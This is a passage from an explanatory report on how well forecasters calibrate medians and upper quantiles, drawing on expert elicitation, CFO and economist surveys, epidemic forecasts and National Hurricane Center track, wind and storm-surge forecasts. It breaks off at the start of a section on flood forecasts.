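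The best rule for combining ranges depends on how overconfident the individuals are. Glaser, Langer and Weber (2013) collected 90% ranges from bank traders and finance students. Among 95 of these people, the ranges contained the truth 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Averaging the bounds leaves the hit rate far below 90% even in large groups, while enveloping raises it to about 100%. The quartile rule comes much closer to the target than averaging does, and most of the improvement comes from the first four people. In data from Soll and Klayman, where the target was 80%, averaging the bounds never raises the hit rate above 65%, while the quartile rule reaches 81.5% with groups of eight.

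The quartile rule works less well for people who are nearly calibrated. Budescu and Du (2007) asked graduate students to forecast share prices. The students' 50% ranges were too wide, their 70% ranges were about right, and their 90% ranges contained 82% of the prices. When the 90% ranges are combined, the quartile rule captures more than 90% of the prices with as few as four people, and enveloping captures 99.4% with eight. Taking the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds works best. Choosing a rule therefore requires some past forecasts from similar people to measure how overconfident such people are.

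### An upper bound alone against a mean alone

None of these experiments compares people who state only an upper quantile with people who state only a mean. Teigen and Jørgensen asked for upper bounds alone, but they were studying the width of ranges. Mandel and colleagues varied the order of the questions, but everyone answered all of them. The central estimates were best guesses or medians, not means, and the hit rates do not separate high misses from low ones.

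A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to give a mean, a 95th percentile or both for a set of skewed quantities. Researchers could then compare the calibration of the means with that of the percentiles. They could also test whether thinking about the upper end improves the central estimate, by comparing the means from people who gave both answers with those from people who gave only a mean. The test would need many quantities as well as many people, because everyone who forecasts the same quantity is judged against the same outcome.

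## Quantile forecasts by experts, economists and epidemiologists

Scientists, chief financial officers and economists have forecast both a centre and a spread for the same quantities, often for decades, and the outcomes are known. These records cannot replace a test that randomly assigns forecasters to state either a mean or an upper quantile.

### Experts weighted by their past answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model" for questions that data cannot answer in time, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 such studies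 with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, or about 12 per study.

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. To compare an expert's results with these shares, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ the share of answers in range i and pᵢ the share that should be there. For a calibrated expert, this number roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability of a result at least this bad. That p-value is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. Analysts multiply it by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow distributions, and weight each expert by the product. Some experts get no weight at all.

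The table applies the formula to four invented experts who each answer ten questions.

| Answers below the 5th percentile | Between the 5th and the median | Between the median and the 95th | Above the 95th percentile | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.02 |

About three quarters of the real experts would fail this test at the 5% level. The test is lenient with so few questions, and the second expert in the table passes even though four answers in ten fell outside the 90% ranges. Most of the experts who fail are therefore probably far from calibrated. But the test combines errors in the tails with errors in the centre. The last expert had no answers outside the 90% ranges and still fails, because nine answers in ten were above the median. The failure rate therefore does not show whether the experts'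 medians or their outer percentiles were worse.

An average surprise rate would also hide a lot of variation. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined roughly 5,000 of the experts' 90% ranges from an earlier collection of these studies and found that overconfidence varied significantly across studies, experts and questions.

The medians were often far off as well. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the medians of each panel, the result missed by at least five times the true value on 71 of 569 questions. When they instead averaged the experts' whole distributions and took the median of the combined distribution, it missed by that much on 35 questions with equal weights and 28 with performance weights. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, the average of their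 medians was 533, and the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

Over 570 questions, the average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.46 times as large as the median of their combined distributions when the experts were weighted equally, and 1.65 times as large when they were weighted by performance. Cooke and colleagues conclude that analysts should ask for uncertainty even if they want only a single number. However, a few very high answers can pull up an average of medians, as in the salmonella example. The comparison did not include the median of the experts' medians, which would also limit the influence of those answers without asking anyone about tails. The gain came from how the analysts combined the answers, so it is not evidence that thinking about extremes improved anyone's own median.

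Combining distributions also seems to correct much of the miscalibration. On questions not used to set the weights, the equally weighted combinations had an average accuracy score of 0.54 and the performance-weighted ones 0.43, where perfect calibration would give 0.5. Each test used only two or three questions, so it could not detect moderate errors. The performance-weighted distributions were narrower, and their combined score for accuracy and informativeness was higher in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that how close one expert's median came to the truth depended modestly on how close other experts' medians came, but whether one expert's 90% range contained the truth depended much less on whether the others' did. An average of distributions can therefore still cover the answer when one expert's range misses it.

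Some experts are also consistently better than others at stating uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each shuffled expert was a random mixture of real ones. The real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

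A long-running survey at Duke University comes closer to comparing a mean with a tail. Each quarter, chief financial officers (CFOs) and other finance executives give the return they expect from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next year. They also give a low figure that they think the actual return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. These 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% range. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 13,346 forecasts from 40 surveys between 2001 and 2011. The table shows where the actual returns fell. The VIX is an index of the volatility that traders expect, calculated from option prices.

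| Surveys | Below the 10th percentile | Inside the range | Above the 90th percentile | Average return minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% | −3.1 points |
| June 2003 to November 2006 (calm markets) | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% | +2.8 points |
| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% | −5.2 points |
| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% | −0.8 points |

Returns exceeded the executives' 90th percentiles about three times as often as they should have, in both calm and turbulent markets. The share of returns below the 10th percentiles varied much more. In the calm years, the 10th percentiles were too low because returns were better than the executives expected.

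The figures omit how often returns exceeded the executives' expected values, but the rate must lie between 33.2% and 69.5%, because every return above the 90th percentile was also above the expected value and every return below the 10th percentile was also below it. Stock returns are nearly symmetric, so we can reasonably treat the expected value as a median, which returns should exceed 50% of the time. The actual rate was at most 19.5 percentage points from that, while the 90th percentile was off by 23.2 points and the 10th by 20.5. The tails were therefore worse calibrated than the centre in percentage points, and the gap is much larger when measured as the ratio of actual to correct rates.

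*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017, which makes the contrast between the executives' central forecasts and their ranges starker. The average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%, but the 80% ranges contained only 31.5% of returns, and only 24.0% in the surveys after mid-2011. The executives' answers implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, while actual returns had one of 17.1.

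The match between the average forecast and the average return is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Everyone surveyed in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, so the record contains only about 16 separate years. With a standard deviation of 17.1 points, the average return over 16 years has a standard error of about 4 points, and the survey could easily miss a bias of that size. The ranges failed by far too much for the small number of years to explain. Forecasts can also be right on average without predicting which years will have higher returns, and Ben-David and colleagues found no significant relationship between the executives' forecasts and the returns that followed.

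Most executives could have improved their tail estimates by looking at past returns. From 1950 to 2011, the 10th percentile of annual returns was −13.4%, the mean 8.4% and the 90th percentile 28.8%. The executives' estimates averaged −2.7%, 5.8% and 11.8%. Their 90th percentile was only 6 points above their mean, compared with 20 points in the historical data, and only 3.4% of them gave a range as wide as the historical one. They did somewhat better with average returns over ten years, where their ranges were 9.4 points wide, compared with 12.4 in the historical data. But that comparison is less reliable because six decades contain few separate ten-year periods.

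Poor numeracy does not seem to explain why the executives' forecast ranges were so narrow. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked them how many years it takes to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubles every year. The answer is 20, and 54% answered between 19 and 21 without a calculator. Those who were further off did not give narrower forecast ranges than the rest.

Experience helped only a little. Boutros and colleagues followed executives who answered repeatedly and found that the executives widened their next range by about 2 points after a miss, from an average of 12.3. At that rate, an executive would need 14 misses to reach the historical width of about 40 points, and the adjustments shrank with each miss, from 3 points after the first to nothing by the ninth. The executives who were worst calibrated at first also adjusted least, widening their ranges by 3% after a miss,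 compared with 24% for the best calibrated. Boutros and colleagues note that a Bayesian who starts out too sure of a low volatility would learn in much the same way, because each surprise changes a strong prior belief only slightly.

### Economists' forecasts of growth and inflation

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' forecasts of the US economy every quarter since 1968. Besides giving single-number forecasts, the economists assign probabilities that add up to 100% to ranges of growth and inflation, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%. Unlike the finance survey, this one has no fixed confidence level, so researchers compare the stated probabilities with how often growth and inflation fall within those ranges.

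In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Campbell and Moore compared economists' confidence with their accuracy across 16,559 forecasts. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two thirds of the time, so outcomes they had in effect ruled out happened in a third of those cases. The forecasts were much too narrow, but a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports little sign of optimistic bias. These figures don't separate outcomes that were higher than forecast from those that were lower, or show how often outcomes exceeded the economists' medians.

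How well economists judge their own uncertainty depends heavily on how far ahead they forecast. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), compares the squared errors of forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with the variance that each economist's probabilities implied. If the economists judged their uncertainty correctly, the ratio should average 1. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between 2 and 4 for both growth and inflation, although the estimates are imprecise and the inflation results are compatible with a ratio of 1. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so the economists were more accurate than they thought.

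These ratios measure the whole spread, not how often outcomes fall beyond a given percentile. If the forecasts were normal and correctly centred, outcomes would exceed the forecast 95th percentile 12% of the time at a ratio of 2 and 21% of the time at a ratio of 4, while the median would be unaffected.

The centres of the forecasts were sometimes wrong, however. Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, found that the average growth forecast was largely unbiased between 1983 and 2010, but that forecasts of inflation seven quarters ahead were too high by nearly half a percentage point. A centre that is too high makes an upper quantile look better and a lower one look worse. Clements also cites earlier studies that did count how many outcomes fell within economists' ranges for inflation and growth about a year ahead, and found markedly fewer than the economists' stated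 probabilities implied.

Clements found the opposite error in forecasts made in the final quarter of the year, when the economists already have data on most of the year whose growth they are forecasting. A range of about half a point either side of the average growth forecast would have been enough for 95% confidence, but the economists' probabilities implied a full point. If the growth forecasts were normally distributed, outcomes would exceed the implied 95th percentile about once in 2,000 forecasts instead of once in 20. For inflation, the stated standard deviation was about two and a half times the actual one. Part of the excess width may come from the survey's format, since an economist who expects growth of almost exactly 2% has to put some probability on both sides of a boundary at 2%.

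The Bank of England's early fan charts, which show a forecast as shaded bands that widen over time, were also too wide. In the charts' first years, inflation stayed closer to the centre than the one-year-ahead bands implied. Forecasters can therefore overstate tail risk, particularly when they base their bands on errors from a more volatile period.

Averaging many people's forecasts improves the centre more reliably than the tails. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Weitz et al., 2026) compares finance chiefs' forecasts of US economic growth with those of professional economists. The finance chiefs disagreed with each other about three times as much as the economists did and made larger individual errors, but their average forecast was about as accurate. Doubling the number of finance chiefs reduced the error of their average by about 11%, compared with the 29% expected if their errors had been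 independent. Adding more forecasters does not remove the errors they all share, so an upper quantile has to allow for them.

### Growth-at-risk

Economists also estimate tails with statistical models. Growth-at-risk measures how badly the economy might do, typically as the 5th percentile of future growth given current conditions. Economists usually estimate it with quantile regression, which weights indicators such as financial stress to minimize the pinball loss at the chosen quantile. In 2019, Adrian and co-authors used this method to show that the lower tail of US growth varies much more over time than the upper tail.

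This happens if uncertainty rises when expected growth falls. Suppose expected growth drops from 2% to 0% in a crisis while the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3 percentage points. With a normal distribution, the 5th percentile falls from −1.3% to −4.9%, but the 95th percentile falls only from 5.3% to 4.9%. Lower expected growth and higher uncertainty both pull the 5th percentile down, but their effects on the 95th nearly cancel. For inflation, uncertainty often rises when prices do, so the upper tail moves more.

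Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and co-authors object that little besides the mean of future growth can be predicted. If they are right, the best forecast of the 5th percentile is close to the forecast mean minus a constant, so a tail model adds little to an ordinary forecast. The scarcity of tail data supports their doubts. Of the 200 quarters in fifty years, about 10 should fall below the 5th percentile, and those cluster in a few recessions.

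One response is to learn from many variables at once. Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles of 116 US economic and financial variables, using monthly data from 1973 to 2023. In their model, a few common factors, such as financial conditions and inflation, drive all the variables, and each factor's level can move together with its volatility. Differences in exposure to these factors explained 55% of the variation in how lopsided the variables' tail risks were. For instance, construction materials had a severe lower tail, while utilities had nearly symmetric risks. When the researchers randomly reassigned the exposures, the pattern disappeared.

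That result suggests that the tails follow a common structure and are not just noise, which is some evidence against the objection. But Caldara and colleagues present their comparison with quantile regression as a check of the model's fit. Their model did better in the tails of inflation and financial variables, and about equally well for real activity, which includes growth. The data include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and fitting the tails of known crises is easier than forecasting those of the next one. Because the objection concerns forecasts, answering it would require a record of percentiles estimated before the outcomes were known, and a comparison with a model that predicts only the mean and keeps the spread constant.

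### Epidemic forecasts

During the pandemic, dozens of teams submitted weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For deaths, they gave 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, so evaluators can check the median and the outer quantiles of the same forecast against the same outcome. An ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts was more consistently accurate than the individual models. Forecasts of cases did worst when case numbers were rising or falling quickly, and far too many outcomes then fell outside even the widest ranges.

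Epidemic growth makes the upper tail especially sensitive to a model's assumptions. Suppose a team expects weekly cases to stay at 1,000, with a standard deviation of 10% for the weekly growth rate. If its model draws a new growth rate each week, the errors partly cancel, and the 95th percentile after four weeks is about 1,390 cases. But if the unknown rate persists for all four weeks, the correct figure is about 1,930, and cases will exceed the team's 95th percentile about 20% of the time. The median is 1,000 in both cases, so checking the medians would not reveal the mistake.

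At the start of a wave, forecasts of the median and the 99th percentile can fail together. If cases surge past the 99th percentile in most states, they also pass the median, and both exceedance rates approach 100% for those weeks. When the wave recedes, the same models may forecast too many cases. Over the whole pandemic, the median's errors in the two phases can cancel and leave an exceedance rate near 50%. The 99th percentile's errors cannot cancel in this way, because only 1% of outcomes should exceed it, so even a period with no exceedances offsets just 1 percentage point of excess. An overall comparison would then favour the median, although it was just as unreliable at the turning points.

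## Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes both a best guess and several tail estimates for the same storms. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters issue a single track and a single maximum wind speed for up to five days ahead. They draw a cone around the track to show where the storm's centre could go. They also give the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone (genesis), the chance of strong winds at particular places, and a height that the storm surge (seawater that the storm's winds push ashore) has a 10% chance of exceeding.

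Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that the cone joins circles along the track. The NHC sizes each circle to contain two thirds of its track errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles at 12 hours to 200 at 120 hours (a nautical mile is 1.15 ordinary miles). Storms should therefore fall outside a given circle about a third of the time, so the edge of the cone is far from a worst case. If the errors followed a two-dimensional bell curve, a circle would need a radius of about 330 nautical miles to contain 95% of them at 120 hours.

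The circles that form the cone are the same size for every storm in an ocean basin, but track errors are smaller for strong storms than for weak ones. The cone is therefore probably too wide for major hurricanes and too narrow for weak storms, even if it covers two thirds of errors across all storms.

### Track and intensity

The table shows the average errors in the NHC's Atlantic forecasts. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind speeds in knots. The bias is the forecast wind speed minus the actual one, so a negative number means storms were stronger than forecast.

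| Hours ahead | Track error, 2025 | Track error, 2020–24 | Wind error, 2025 | Wind error, 2020–24 | Wind bias, 2025 | Wind bias, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.1 | 23.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| 48 | 53.4 | 58.7 | 13.7 | 10.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| 72 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 15.8 | 10.9 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 96 | 110.5 | 128.7 | 17.5 | 12.4 | −5.1 | +0.1 |
| 120 | 162.0 | 185.4 | 20.4 | 13.6 | −8.8 | −1.6 |

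Errors in central track forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. In 2024, the forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025).

In the 2021–25 record, the mean track error is above the median at every lead time. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to a few very large misses, such as those for Philippe in 2023. Some gap would exist even without them, because a distance cannot be negative. If the errors followed a two-dimensional bell curve, the mean would be 6% above the median.

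Forecasts with a low average error can still share a bias. In 2025, the 120-hour forecasts were on average 120 nautical miles east-northeast of where the storms went, compared with a bias of 11 nautical miles in the previous five years. Their mean error was only 162 nautical miles, so most of them must have missed in roughly the same direction. There were just 64 of these forecasts, many made six hours apart for the same storm, so a few misjudged storms could explain the whole bias.

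Forecasts of wind speed did worse. Their average error 48 hours ahead was 13.7 knots, against an official goal of 10. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this mainly to rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 such episodes, only slightly more than usual, but they accounted for about 10% of all forecasts because the season had few forecasts overall.

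The forecasters do not seem to have lost skill in 2025. The season was harder to forecast. A simple statistical model, which uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour, had errors 40% larger than usual at 48 hours. The NHC's errors were 41% smaller than that model's, compared with 39% smaller in 2020–24.

The bias toward low forecasts four and five days ahead is more relevant to the tail. In the Atlantic, this bias was much larger than in previous years, and three hurricanes that reached Category 5, the top of the wind scale, may account for much of it. In the eastern Pacific, the bias is persistent: five-day forecasts were 5.7 knots too low in 2025 and 5.6 knots too low in 2020–24. In both basins, the largest long-range errors tend to be for storms that became much stronger than forecast.

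This pattern doesn't prove that the forecasters misjudge extremes. If storms have a small chance of becoming far stronger than expected, a forecaster who correctly states the median every time will still be too low on average. A forecast of a single wind speed also doesn't include an upper quantile to check.

In 2025, track errors were generally low for the strongest hurricanes, including Humberto and Melissa, but wind forecasts for Humberto had large errors while it was rapidly intensifying.

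The NHC scores forecasts of rapid intensification by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of cases in which it was predicted, occurred, or both. False alarms lower the score, which guards against the forecaster's dilemma. In 2023–25, official forecasts scored higher than the models available in real time. But the comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms for storms that never did.

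### AI weather models

2025 was the first year NHC forecasters used AI weather models in real time. These models predict from patterns in past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Cangialosi and colleagues compared official forecasts with the average of an ensemble, or set of forecasts, from a Google DeepMind model. The table also includes the Global Forecast System (GFS), a physics-based model run by the US National Weather Service. The table covers only forecasts for which every model was available, so the official errors differ slightly from those above.

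| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| Atlantic track, 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 48 hours | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 120 hours | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |
| Atlantic wind, 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 20.2 |
| Atlantic wind, 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 32.2 |
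| Eastern Pacific wind, 48 hours | 10.3 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 120 hours | 14.2 | 16.7 | 18.5 |

For the average storm, the DeepMind model's track forecasts were as good as or better than the human forecasters' at most lead times. Its wind speed forecasts were about as good as theirs in the Atlantic but worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

These results are much less informative about record-breaking storms. *Summary of 2025 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Klotzbach, Bell and Silvers, 2025) reports that Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica with winds of 160 knots, which tied the record for an Atlantic landfall. A model trained on past weather has almost no examples of storms that strong, so its accuracy on ordinary storms is weak evidence of how well it will forecast the next record. The Atlantic averages come from a season with three Category 5 hurricanes,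 which is mildly encouraging, but they don't separate those hurricanes from the rest.

The average of an ensemble is also a poor guide to extremes. If one forecast in five has a storm's winds peaking at 140 knots and the others have them peaking at 80, the average is 92 knots, which matches none of the forecasts. A fair test of the model's tail forecasts would compare outcomes with the ensemble's upper quantiles, over enough seasons to include many intense hurricanes.

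### Genesis and wind-speed probabilities

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use their own judgment to estimate the probability that a tropical cyclone will form in the next two days and the next seven, in steps of 10 percentage points. The early Atlantic forecasts, which began in 2007, were slightly too high. The center's *Graphical Tropical Weather Outlook* page reports that cyclones formed 6% of the time when the average forecast was 8%, 34% when it was 37%, and 62% when it was 70%.

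More recent errors are mostly in the other direction. In the table, "too low" means that storms formed more often than forecast.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | Well calibrated, but slightly too low at 70–90% | Well calibrated |
| Atlantic, 7 days | Too low at 10–30%, better at higher levels | Too low at most levels |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Well calibrated | Slightly too low at 30–80% |
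| Eastern Pacific, 7 days | Too low at 10–80% | Too low, especially at 10–70% |

The 2025 results come from 664 forecasts in the Atlantic and 721 in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters reassess the same disturbance every six hours, so the number of independent cases is much smaller. But the seven-day forecasts were too low in both basins over three seasons, so chance is a less likely explanation. Forecasters seem to understate the probability of genesis a week ahead, including when they consider it unlikely.

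The NHC calculates wind-speed probabilities with a computer simulation, which DeMaria, Knaff and colleagues describe in *Improvements to the Operational Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probability Model*. The simulation creates 1,000 alternative versions of a storm by adding errors from the previous five years of forecasts to the official forecast of its track and wind speed. The probability of hurricane-force winds in a town is the share of versions in which such winds reach it. Since 2010, the simulation has drawn from larger past track errors when weather models disagree about a storm's path, and from smaller ones when they agree. This improved the accuracy of the Atlantic probabilities by 1% to 4% for forecasts 24 hours or more ahead.

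DeMaria and colleagues checked the forecasts for 2008–11. Across the Atlantic and the Pacific combined, winds occurred almost exactly as often as forecast at every level of probability. But the probabilities were too high in the eastern Pacific and too low in the western Pacific, and these errors partly cancelled in the combined results.

They also checked the probabilities that a storm would be a tropical storm or a hurricane at a given time. In the Atlantic, the average gap between forecast and observed frequencies was 4.4 percentage points for tropical storms and 4.1 for hurricanes. In the eastern Pacific, the gaps were 10.7 and 3.6 points. The hurricane probabilities were therefore fairly well calibrated, but four seasons had too few cases to check the probabilities for individual hurricane categories, such as Category 5.

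### Seasonal ranges

Researchers at Colorado State University forecast activity for the whole Atlantic hurricane season. In 2025 they gave 70% ranges for nine measures, such as the number of hurricanes, on four dates between April and August. Klotzbach and colleagues report that about 72% of the outcomes fell within these ranges, which looks like nearly perfect calibration.

Of the 36 ranges, 26 contained the outcome, and in the other 10 the outcome was below the range. The season had 5 hurricanes, which was below all four hurricane ranges, the first of which was 7 to 12 and the last 6 to 10. If a 70% range leaves 15% on each side, about five outcomes should have been above the ranges and five below. None was above, so the upper ends may have been too high.

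One season is too little evidence to settle this. The four forecasts concern the same outcome, and the nine measures overlap, because a season with few hurricanes tends to have few hurricane days. The upper ends could easily all be too low in a busier year.

The 2026 season again had fewer hurricanes than forecast. In June, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NHC's parent agency, forecast 8 to 14 named storms, 3 to 6 hurricanes and 1 to 3 major hurricanes, according to Climate Impact Company's *All Seasonal TC Forecasts Updated…Below Normal El Nino Year* (2026). Colorado State forecast 5 hurricanes. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that the season had 10 named storms but only one hurricane, which became a major one.

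A low hurricane count is also a poor guide to the strength of the worst storm, so an upper quantile for the number of hurricanes can't replace one for their strength. The 2025 season, for example, had the fewest Atlantic hurricanes in ten years but the second-most Category 5 hurricanes on record.

### How P-Surge builds an upper quantile

Storm surge depends on where a storm lands, how strong and large it is, how fast it moves and the shape of the coast. Small errors in the forecast track can therefore change the predicted surge at a given place by many feet. The NHC's surge model, P-Surge, uses the forecasters' past errors to produce a distribution of possible surge heights.

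Penny, Alaka and colleagues, in *Operational Storm Surge Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center*, describe the method. P-Surge starts with the official forecast and varies four things:

- **Strength:** a weak, a medium and a strong version, with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%.
- **Forward speed:** seven versions with equal weights.
- **Track:** parallel tracks on both sides of the forecast, covering about 90% of the expected sideways error.
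- **Size:** a small, a medium and a large version, based on ten years of errors in forecasting storm size.

For the first three, P-Surge assumes normally distributed errors and calculates their spread from the NHC's average errors over five years. If the average wind error is 10 knots, the standard deviation is 12.5 knots. The strong version is at the 85th percentile, so its winds are about 13 knots above the forecast.

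P-Surge combines every strength, speed, track and size, which gives roughly 200 to 1,200 storms. Each storm's weight is the product of the weights for those four characteristics. Gonzalez and Taylor, in *Development of the NWS' Probabilistic Tropical Storm Surge Model*, give the example 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.00168, or about 0.2% of the total. A simpler physical model then calculates how high each storm would push the water at every point on the coast.

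To find the 10% level at one point, P-Surge in effect ranks the storms by surge height there and adds up their weights, starting with the highest surge. Suppose storms with 4% of the weight bring 12 feet of water to a harbour, another 5% bring 10 feet, and another 6% bring 9 feet. The running total rises from 4% to 9% to 15%, so it passes 10% at 9 feet, which is the 10% level.

The width of P-Surge's distribution comes from the forecasters' past errors, whereas the finance chiefs' ranges for stock returns came from their own sense of uncertainty.

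P-Surge can still understate the tail. It has no tracks beyond the central 90% and no storms stronger than the 85th percentile of the wind errors. It also assumes errors follow a bell curve, although rapid intensification produces more large underestimates than a bell curve would. If the next storm is harder to forecast than those of the past five years, the spread will be too small.

### Hurricane Laura

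Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana on 27 August 2020. About 42 hours earlier, the official forecast predicted landfall near the Texas border with winds of 100 knots. When Penny and colleagues ran the surge model on that forecast alone, it showed the greatest danger between the border and the town of Cameron, to the east.

Laura landed about 30 nautical miles further east than forecast, near Cameron, with winds of 130 knots. The worst surge was mostly east of the town, outside the area the single forecast had marked as most dangerous. That 30-mile difference was smaller than the average Atlantic track errors in 2020–24, which were 46 nautical miles at 36 hours and 59 at 48 hours. A fairly accurate central forecast therefore still pointed to the wrong stretch of coast.

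The 10% level from the same official forecast was above 9 feet from southeast Texas to Vermilion Bay in Louisiana, including the area that Laura hit hardest. The NHC issued a surge warning for a longer stretch, from San Luis Pass in Texas to the mouth of the Mississippi.

The 10% level showed how much of the coast was in danger, which the single forecast could not do, but that doesn't mean it got the height right. Surveyors later found a mark near the town of Creole that showed water 17.1 feet above the ground, and water can rise above the 10% level even where that level is more than 9 feet. If the surge did exceed the 10% level there, a single storm would not show that the level was wrong.

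### Was the 10% level right?

Penny and colleagues tested three versions of P-Surge on 25 storms from 2008 to 2020, with up to six forecasts for each landfall. They compared the forecasts with the highest water levels recorded by tide stations and temporary sensors. About 40% of the measurements were more than 6 feet above a fixed reference level, and 10% were more than 9 feet above it.

Sixty hours before landfall, all three versions generally underestimated the probabilities of storm surge above 6 feet and above 9 feet. The newest version, which the NHC adopted in 2021, forecasts the size of storms better, and its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies.

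Penny and colleagues do not report how often the surge exceeded the 10% level, the height it was forecast to have a 10% chance of exceeding. They instead checked the forecast probabilities that the water would exceed a fixed height. If the probabilities of high water were too low, the 10% level was probably too low as well, and the surge probably exceeded it more than 10% of the time. But Penny and colleagues grouped the forecasts into wide bands, the lowest from 0% to 20%, so the size of the error at exactly 10% is unknown.

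How the study chose and matched measurements could also have affected the result, in both directions. It used tide stations within about 300 kilometres of the worst-hit areas, and storms that struck land or came close. This leaves out some places where P-Surge gave a warning and little happened, so the forecasts may look lower than they were. But the study compared each measurement with the highest forecast among 25 neighbouring grid cells, which makes the forecasts look higher. Sensors can also fail in extreme conditions, leaving high surges unrecorded.

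The effective sample is also smaller than the storms' 1,270 measurements. If high water at different sensors in the same storm had a correlation of 0.2, the measurements would provide only about as much information as 115 independent ones. The probabilities could therefore be somewhat better or worse calibrated than the test suggests.

### Useful for decisions, but not necessarily calibrated

The NHC treats the 10% level as a reasonable worst case and uses it to decide where to issue surge warnings. Penny and colleagues explain that a missed flood is more serious than a false alarm because lives are at risk. The 10% level is meant to catch most dangerous surges without warning too much of the coast, so they also judged the model by how well it separates places that flood from those that do not.

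On that measure, the new version is clearly better. Sixty hours before landfall, 80% of the places where the surge reached 6 feet had a forecast probability of at least 10%, compared with 65% in the oldest version. Raising every probability would also have flagged more of these places, but with more false alarms, and the new version did have more false alarms at this threshold. With a threshold of 20%, however, it had about as many false alarms as the oldest version had at 10% and still flagged more of the places that flooded, so it was also better at distinguishing dangerous places from safe ones.

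Calibration matters when someone takes the probabilities literally. Suppose evacuating a district costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if the surge exceeds 9 feet, so evacuation is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. If the true chances are twice the stated ones, an official who trusts the forecast will not evacuate a district with a stated chance of 6%, although the true chance is 12%. An official who knows about the error can evacuate above a stated 5% instead, and the forecast is then as useful as a calibrated one because it still ranks the districts correctly.

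DeMaria and colleagues make a similar distinction for wind. They looked for the probability threshold that made yes-or-no warnings best match the area that had strong winds. That threshold suits people for whom a missed storm and a false alarm are about equally bad. They recommend a lower threshold, applied to the same forecast, for people who can't risk being caught unprepared.

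## Flood forecasts

River gauges can supply far more exceedance counts than storm surges do, because many have recorded water levels for decades, in ordinary flow as well as in floods. Hydrologists use these records to estimate upper quantiles for a river's level over the coming hours or days. They also use them to estimate design floods, such as the "100-year flood", which a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. Engineers use design floods to size bridges and levees.

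### From an ensemble to a river level

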